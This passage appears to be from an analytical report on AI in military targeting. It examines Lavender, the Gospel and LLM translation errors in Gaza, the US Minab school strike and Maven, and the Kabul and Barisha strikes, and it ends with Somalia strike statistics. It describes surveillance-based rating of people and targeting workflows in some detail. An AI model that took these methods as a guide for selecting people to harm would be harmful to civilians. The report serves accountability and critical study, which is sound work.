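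Good reviewers also cannot fully correct a poor list. When the invented territory's system screened everyone, it flagged 27,000 fighters and 97,000 civilians. Reviewers who rejected 80 per cent of the flagged civilians and approved every flagged fighter would still approve 19,400 civilians, 42 per cent of everyone they approved.

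## Gaza, as officers and documents describe it

The most detailed public account of an army using software to pick out people, rather than sites, as targets comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and republished by the AI Incident Database (2024). All six had served in the war that began on 7 October 2023 and had worked first-hand with AI that produced targets.

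The officers describe two main systems. Lavender rates people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets. No account describes either as generative. Separate reporting describes the use of generative models to translate intercepted calls, and an LLM that Israeli intelligence has been building.

### How Lavender rated people

The officers said that in earlier wars only senior commanders counted as "human targets", whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians around. Before such an attack, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war.

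The army used Lavender to find suspected militants. Its developers supplied data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics they shared, looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating. An officer who spoke to the Associated Press (AP) said the ratings drew on intercepted phone calls and on family ties, such as having a father who was a known militant and had been in prison.

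The best-known inputs attributed to Lavender, such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone or address, are less certain. They come from a 2021 book on building a "target machine", which does not mention Lavender. Its author later commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that Human Rights Watch found similar methods in Israeli military publications but cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible.

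Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, or 1.6 per cent of the population. That figure does not show how many were attacked. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said 37,000 was the peak and that the total changed with the score threshold. He said that on days when too few people scored above the threshold, his unit attacked people with lower scores because superiors kept shouting for more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

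### Where the 10 per cent error rate comes from

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for general use. Because the sample included only people Lavender had already selected, the 90 per cent figure estimates precision. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be mistakes. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

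Other uncertainties matter more than the sample size. The sources describe the check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries. The legal test is whether someone belongs to the armed wing or takes a direct part in hostilities. No public account explains what evidence the checkers used. If they read the same records that Lavender had scored, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. The result also applies to one threshold at one time, so it may not hold for the days when B.'s unit used a lower threshold.

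The officers said Lavender wrongly flagged people whose communications resembled those of militants, including police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using an operative's old phone. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Another asked whether an unpaid helper or a former member counts as a Hamas operative, a question that data on phone use cannot settle.

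### The 20-second check

Once the army approved Lavender for general use, the officers said, they had to treat its output essentially as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. For junior suspects, they checked only that the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

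A quick check that the voice was male could reveal that an operative had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to another man, such as his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to take a day or more to review and approve a single strike. Reviewing a list of 37,000 names would take 740,000 person-days if 20 people spent a day on each name, and about 206 hours if one person spent 20 seconds on each.

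Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home. An officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Sometimes a bomb hit the house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time whether he was there.

Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. The officers expected civilians to be in the house, so relatives killed under such a rule had not been misidentified, and even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have protected them.

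### The Gospel

The Gospel has been in use since 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises a public explanation from June 2024, in which the Israeli military said the system combines intelligence and directs analysts towards objects that may be connected to armed groups. Analysts must then investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that Israel had gone from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in a day during the operation of May 2021. He was referring to targets the system proposed, not those the air force struck.

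By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military told reporters that it used AI to select many of them and that its Gospel system helped reduce civilian casualties, while critics called the system unproven.

The officers did not give Abraham an error rate for the Gospel. A soldier who worked with Israeli targeting systems told the AP that AI might wrongly flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even though he lives somewhere else, so people have to confirm who is inside before a strike.

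### The Israeli military's replies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the officers' account. Its fullest answer is a statement to the Guardian. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the statement on 3 April, the day Abraham's article appeared. In a passage printed in International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the IDF called some of the claims "baseless" and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law.

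The military says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives.

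According to the statement, the procedures also require assessing each strike individually for its expected military advantage and civilian harm. The military says that commanders judge proportionality on the information available beforehand, and that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It considers members of an organised armed group and anyone who directly participates in hostilities to be lawful targets, and says this policy did not change during the war.

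The military also says it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings. It calls unguided bombs standard weapons and says its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them. It says a clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. It accuses Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals and schools and of using civilians as human shields. It says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

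In a separate reply to Abraham, the military called its tools "auxiliary" aids to officers and denied that a kill list existed. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender again on 7 April (UPI, 2024). In February 2025 the military told the AP that analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, which they then examine independently, together with high-ranking officers. It said the tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped minimise civilian casualties.

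Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military's and officers' accounts still conflict, partly because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. This does not fully explain the conflict, because the officers say the army itself gave permission to skip the independent examination.

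The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. "Colonel Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's AI centre, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. The machine was in use in May 2021, so it may have been a predecessor of Lavender, which the officers say the army developed for the current war.

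### Machine translation and a list of students

Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press (AP), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that Israel was using commercial AI models in its wars in Gaza and Lebanon. By March 2024, the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher than just before the 7 October attack. A longer AP version drew on internal company data and interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former technology workers.

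An intelligence officer said the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. Staff can then cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems. The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but did not show which OpenAI models were used. The investigation therefore does not establish that OpenAI's Whisper, which can invent speech, transcribed any call in a target file.

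One officer said translation software once chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube. The person checking the translation at first missed the error. The officer, who was there by chance, noticed it before it could put people discussing payments on target lists. Khlaaf's story of a "payment" that became a "payload" seems to refer to the same case.

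The military says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. This is compatible with the officer's story, in which a person checked the translation and missed the error. Files on individuals list the time and participants of each intercepted call, but an analyst has to take an extra step to hear the audio or see a translated transcript. The officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations, though the AP does not connect any of them with a particular strike.

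In his second example, a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic was attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 high school students due to take an exam in one area of Gaza, and the system had treated them as potential militants. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and the officer said the students could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake. The AP does not say that a generative model was responsible, and a program that simply links people whose names appear in the same document could make the same error.

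The AP also investigated a strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that hit a family's car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had probably pinpointed a residence, but that the mistake could have happened at any stage, including when people chose which vehicle to hit. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

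About three months after the investigation, Microsoft publicly acknowledged supplying AI to the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported.

### A language model trained on intercepted calls

Unit 8200 has also been training its own LLM on intercepted Arabic conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project exists. One put the training data at 100 billion words. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the report could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

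Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who introduced himself as the project's lead, described the model in a public lecture in 2024. He said the army needed its own model because existing ones could process formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model covers Palestinian and Lebanese speech. Training on dialects could reduce the high error rates that laboratory tests found for them.

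The army wants the model to answer questions about individuals. Ori Goshen is co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He said an officer could ask the model whether two people had ever met. He warned that such models hallucinate, and an officer could mistake an invented meeting for a real one unless the answer links to a recording.

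Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models to classify information and to transcribe and translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew. Two sources said the models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders in the West Bank can read the Hebrew text and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centres. The sources described arrests in the West Bank, not air strikes in Gaza. They worried less about the models' accuracy than about how many arrests the models make possible.

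The military would not answer specific questions about the project. It said professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technological tools, to ensure that the intelligence is as accurate as possible.

### The debate in 2026

The argument over Lavender revived in autumn 2026 after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In September, the German outlet Netzpolitik published *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Any such finding depends on whether the officers described Lavender's use correctly.

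Neustein (2026) defended the system in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article on an Israeli news site. According to a summary by Lebanon24, she argued that Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held hostages and allies were pressing for a shorter war. She also argued that checking everything by hand might have led the army to use less precise methods, and that human analysts make biased decisions too. These are reasons to use software to speed up the work, but they do not show that a 20-second check was adequate.

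Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the danger lies partly in software errors but also in how AI let the army present mass bombing as thousands of separate, lawful decisions. He cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

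That exchange supports B.'s description of pressure for more targets, but it does not show how many of the people added later were civilians. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel's claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is harder to prove, because it depends on how the army would have fought with older methods.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

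The table groups the main claims by who made them, alongside the military's position, because readers can easily mistake several claims from one officer for agreement among several officers.

| Claim | Who supports it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants | Several of Abraham's sources and an officer who spoke to the AP | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
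| About 37,000 people marked | Four sources | Denies that a kill list exists |
| About 10 per cent wrongly flagged | Sources whose number Abraham does not give, including B. | Gives no error rate |
| A check only that the target was male | Several sources; the 20 seconds comes from B. | Says analysts must examine targets independently |
| A lower threshold on slow days | B. | No specific reply |
| Ministry employees in the training data | One source | No specific reply |
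| The "payment" error and the student list | One officer | Says an Arabic speaker must review translations |
| An LLM trained on intercepted Arabic | Three sources and a public lecture | Would not discuss details |

The AP officer's description of the ratings adds support, but both he and Abraham's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot rule out that he was one of the original six. The Guardian's coverage was not fully independent either, because +972 shared the officers' accounts with it. Fortune said it could not verify the accounts.

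The officers had direct knowledge, and several described their own part in deadly attacks, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. But an officer who feels responsible for deaths may find it easier to say that a machine chose the targets. B.'s account was partly favorable to the system, since he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

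The testimony also conflicts on timing. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two. Other sources said the army approved general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and one said the tracking programs did not cover everyone on Lavender's list until some weeks later. If E. is right, most of those attacks happened before officers relied fully on Lavender. The officers may have worked in different units, but the published accounts do not resolve the conflict.

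Some documentary evidence is independent of these officers' accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined material the Israeli military had published, including personal data on Gaza residents that it apparently put online by mistake. It concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the concern about input quality, but it does not confirm Lavender's error rate or how long officers spent on each target.

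RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. The military has not published logs that could show how long an officer kept each file open, whether he played the original recording and which threshold applied that day. Nor has it published the sample of several hundred names, which could show what the checkers counted as a correct identification.

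## United States strikes, from Minab back to Barisha

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake began with a database entry that described the site as it had been about a decade earlier. It concerned a building, whereas the dispute over Gaza is largely about software that rated people.

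The fullest account comes from officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times carried in September. They described a number of people missing chances over several years to correct the entry or question the target, rather than one catastrophic decision.

### The entry that nobody corrected

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The base was a lawful target, and the school's site had once been part of it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis that draws on New York Times reporting, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence, took down watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also added a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and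 pink. Commercial satellite images show the dividing walls complete by 2017 and a football pitch and play markings on the ground a year later.

The school had also been visible online for years. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) notes that Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Nobody corrected the main entry. In February 2026 the coding that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to US Central Command (CENTCOM) still marked the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, CENTCOM officers reportedly drew up coordinates from that coding without checking it against current images.

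The 2019 note alters the explanation that circulated in March, when Albergotti wrote that US officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite pictures. It shows that someone had recognised the changes and written them down. A more observant analyst, or an image model that spotted the football pitch, would have made no difference if the finding had gone into the same unconnected system.

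A target list becomes less accurate over time, even if every entry was correct when it was added. Albergotti's sources thought the Minab compound probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. If one site in 1,000 changed from military to civilian use each year and nobody updated the list, about 10 in every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years. The true rate of change is unknown, but American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this war, so even a rare kind of error was likely to matter.

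### From the database to the missiles

The officials said the Trump administration's desire for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. The IRGC's naval arm was high on CENTCOM's list. The school site went into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, alongside other candidates, and was recommended as a target for the first day. The officials' account does not make clear whether a ranking program, an LLM or a staff member using Maven made the recommendation.

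Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. That work includes checking how well each target fits the aims of the operation, and the school site, as the database described it, fitted perfectly. Doing this work more slowly would have exposed the error only if somebody had used the extra time to look at a recent picture of the site.

Human reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images of the site pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The procedure is weak because the comparison that could reveal a change is run only after someone already suspects one.

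Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. This was an error of omission, in the terms used in the experiments on reviewers. Suppose 1 per cent of entries are out of date and staff think Maven catches nine in ten of them. When Maven raises no alert about a target, they would estimate the chance that the target's entry is stale at about 0.1 per cent. If Maven makes no such check, the chance is still 1 per cent, ten times what they believe.

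Lawyers, imagery specialists, commanders and launch crews also take part in the American process, but adding people helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose six people handle a file in turn, and anyone who opens a recent image has an even chance of noticing the playground. The chance that nobody notices it is 1 in 64 if all six open an image, but 1 in 2 if five of them read only the database label. Just Security similarly argues that the military lawyers' review would not have revealed the mistake if it started from the old classification.

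Civilian-harm staff, whose job includes looking at the surroundings of a target, never saw the file. They map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the headcount across several of them fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. At an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take ten people two and a half working weeks and one person about six months.

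The cuts were only part of the reason. Commanders had also decided to keep the group out of planning and operations. Its review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials did not claim that a review would have saved the school, and an overworked reviewer who trusted the same database might also have approved the target. But no other step described in the published accounts focused mainly on the civilian surroundings.

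On the morning of the attack, the school announced that it was closing because war had begun. According to Airwars (2026), many bereaved parents say they had half an hour or less between the announcement and the first explosion. Teachers stayed with the children who were still waiting.

The officials said two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, and most of the witnesses in the Airwars file describe two. Just Security and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three attacks. The interval between the explosions is also uncertain. A teacher who was in the yard put it at less than a minute, and a pupil remembered a few seconds. But a Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal led pupils to a prayer room and telephoned parents, and that the second missile hit that room. Staff had also been calling parents about the closure, so some accounts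 may have merged the two rounds of calls.

If several minutes separated the missiles, an operator might have seen the result of the first and diverted or withheld the second. If the gap was less than a minute, the missiles were almost certainly part of one planned salvo, and the last real chance to stop the second came before the first launch.

### Counting the dead

Early death tolls ranged from about 150 to 175. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave the highest figure on 11 March, and a few days later Reuters (2026) quoted Iranian officials who said that 168 children had died. Outsiders could do little to check the early figures. Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath, which help establish the damage but are a poor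 basis for counting the dead.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Turse | at least 175 | not given |
| March | Just Security | at least 165 | not given |
| March | Iranian officials, in Reuters | not given | 168 |
| April | Prosecutor of Minab County, in Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |
| October | Airwars | at least 157 | 123 |

Iranian state media had earlier given 168 as the total number of dead, including adults, so the officials in Geneva probably applied the total to the children alone. The prosecutor's later figure, which followed DNA testing, comprises 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Boys studied on the ground floor of the school and girls above them, although many reports call it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 dead pupils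 were boys.

Airwars counts the dead by name, and its minimum count is 157 named people. Its researchers accept a death reported by a government official only if an independent source also mentions the person, and they reconstructed family trees to link siblings and parents. One passage in the Airwars file still gives 152 dead and 117 children, apparently from an earlier stage of the work.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also reports 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). It credits the number to "independent investigators", and both figures match those of Airwars exactly. The mission may have adopted an existing count, in which case its count does not independently confirm Airwars's. The remaining disagreement, between 156 and 157 dead, is tiny for an attack on this scale. According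 to Bloomberg, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

### Human error, reliance on AI and Palantir's denial

Many critics blamed AI within days, partly because the press had just reported the military's use of Claude. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, rejected this and blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists long before a war. They said AI mainly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that planners had chosen in advance.

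Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. He says a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the attack. His argument is stronger for the search, since the school's name and location were public and an LLM with a search tool could probably have found them. It is less certain that AI would have read the images correctly, because vision-language models performed unevenly when Lai and colleagues asked them to tell civilian sites from military ones. Somebody would also have had to run either tool on a site that nobody doubted.

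The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later did list AI among the causes, saying that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on the AI embedded in Maven. They also cited gaps in the intelligence, the rushed schedule and the cuts in civilian-harm staff. They had taken part in the investigation, so they knew more than former officials could have known in March. But there were limits on what they could disclose, and they work for the institution whose conduct is in question. They may find it easier to blame a program, or a secretary's staff cuts, than to blame colleagues.

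The accounts from March and September are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. Former officials explained how people produced a wrong entry in the database, and the investigators added a reason why other people later failed to question it. Trusting software to perform a check that it does not perform is a human error, but one that would not occur without the software.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Maven could have worked as the contract required and still have misled its users if the screen did not show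 which checks it had left out. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for flaws in the intelligence behind a target. This shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that anyone had asked for it before February.

No public evidence shows that a generative model made the error. The classification dates from when the site belonged to the base, before the separation of 2013 to 2016 and years before militaries had LLMs, so no LLM can have created it. A model could only have repeated it or failed to detect that it conflicted with other information. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether AI-assisted mapping tools had passed on the old label, although officials thought such a tool was unlikely to be the source of the error. The analysis argues that if Maven took in the old codes without checking them, it may have "laundered" them by giving them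 an unearned look of analytical confidence.

An LLM could plausibly have contributed to the error. Albergotti writes that models such as Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. If one of them summarised the file on the Minab base, it could have dropped the date of the classification, as in the story of the seed shed, or left out a mention of a school. LLMs may also have had no part in this target. The phrase "AI embedded in Maven" is too broad to show whether one was involved, but stored prompts and outputs would, if the military kept them.

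### The unpublished report and the UN's finding

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were probably American, the officials said, and by 11 March an initial inquiry had found a "targeting error", as Turse reported. President Trump at first attributed the attack to Iran, which does not have Tomahawks. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said only that the strike "correlated" with an American one. In July Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

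The full investigation began in March and, according to the officials, was nearly complete months before September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported a further delay in a related review of the intelligence. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No version had been published by early December 2026.

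Congress may force the Pentagon to disclose the final report of its investigation, though perhaps not to the public. A provision in the House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

The UN mission has made the most formal finding so far. In September it concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a term that covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's reasoning that American forces struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission found no sign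 of military use of the school. It reached a similar conclusion about a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, where it counted 22 civilians killed or injured. CENTCOM had said in March that it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

Just Security's analysis in March had been more cautious. It argued that relying on years-old data about a fixed site, when unclassified satellite pictures showed that the site had changed, was hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared at the time to have known that the building was a school. The analysis described a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic, because that charge can be based on negligence.

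The two positions differ mostly over how much the people who approved the attack knew. The analyst's 2019 note does not settle this, because a warning in an unconnected system does not show that commanders were warned. A July report might settle it: Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), citing CNN, says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an obvious interest in the claim. If the claim is accurate, people overrode software that had flagged stale data, which is close to the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

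The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg mentioned only an old entry for a naval building, which calls for different checks than a fresh tip about a person. The two accounts could both be true if the site was already on the list and the tip moved the strike up to the first day.

### Al-Rawi's death and the missing records

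Investigators of the Minab strike had a known database entry to trace, but the military could not say whether AI had been involved in the 2024 American airstrike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a civilian.

Officials had been more open about whole waves of strikes. On 2 February 2024 American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three US soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets for those strikes. She was describing object detection, which is not generative AI.

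Such a statement does not show whether AI contributed to any particular strike. If computer vision contributed to 30 of 85 targets, somebody who knew only that a civilian had died at one of the 85 would put the chance of AI involvement at about 35 per cent. "AI-assisted" can also describe very different roles. A program may have found a rocket launcher that no analyst had seen, drawn a box around a depot that had been on the target list for years, or been running on a screen while an officer made the decision by other means. Only in the first case would the strike clearly not have happened without the program.

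Without a record that links detections to strikes, the military cannot calculate how often its detectors contribute to civilian deaths, or show that they do not. When a company or a commander says there is no evidence that software was at fault, the statement is useful only if someone kept records that could have shown a fault.

### Kabul, August 2021

People made a comparable mistake in Kabul without any publicly known help from AI. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

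Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. The military had intelligence that another attack was coming and might involve a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drone crews followed Ahmadi for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he carried for explosives. After the missile hit, officials cited a large second explosion as proof that the car had contained a bomb. Investigators later thought a gas tank had probably caused that explosion.

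The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile struck, though he said the child was easy to miss in real time.

In Kabul, as in the invented case of the seed shed, an initial suspicion shaped how people interpreted ordinary objects, and the damage then seemed to confirm the suspicion. People inferred that there were explosives without a language model suggesting it, so the strike counts against the argument that removing AI from targeting would prevent such deaths.

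The crews in Kabul watched a single target all day and misread what they saw, whereas published accounts of Minab describe almost nobody looking at the site. Faster targeting can bring many such unexamined targets to the point of attack at once, so Kabul does not show that AI makes no difference.

The aftermath also differed. The Pentagon admitted the Kabul mistake on 17 September 2021, 19 days after the strike and a week after a New York Times investigation contradicted its account. The Biden administration then built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, partly in response to Kabul. Hegseth cut these teams before the war with Iran.

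### A correct detection at Barisha

AI's role is clearest in the oldest of these cases. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Most surveillance aircraft and sensors were pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press, carrying coffee and pumpkin seeds.

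In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an article for The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts a strike in which Project Maven's computer vision, an older, non-generative type of object detector, picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters opened fire, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

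The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results, so nobody outside the military can compare the detector's output with how the commander interpreted it.

Based on the published facts, the detector correctly reported a vehicle. This would count as a success in an accuracy test, because the false positive arose only when people treated the vehicle as hostile.

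The detection still mattered, because it forced a decision that nobody would otherwise have faced. If the detector had missed the van, as the human observers did, the three men might have driven home. But the same alert could have saved American lives if the van had been full of armed men heading for the compound, and that is the reason to have such a detector on a raid. The value of the alert depends on what a commander can find out next. At Barisha, the sensors that might have tracked the van and shown how the men behaved were trained on the compound. A better detector would have found the van sooner, or found more vans, but it would have given the commander no information about the people inside.

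## Strike statistics before and after AI

Individual cases such as Barisha and Minab can show how an error happened, but not whether AI made such errors more or less common. Answering that requires comparing many strikes with and without AI. Shabibi published such a comparison in November 2026, using Airwars data on Somalia, where American forces had fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for over a decade. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of his article, cites Manson's reporting that Project Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Maven brought computer vision for drone footage, not a generative model, so the results do not carry over to LLMs.

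### Somalia before and after Maven

The counts in the table cover the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. They come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the article. Deaths per strike are the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
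| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

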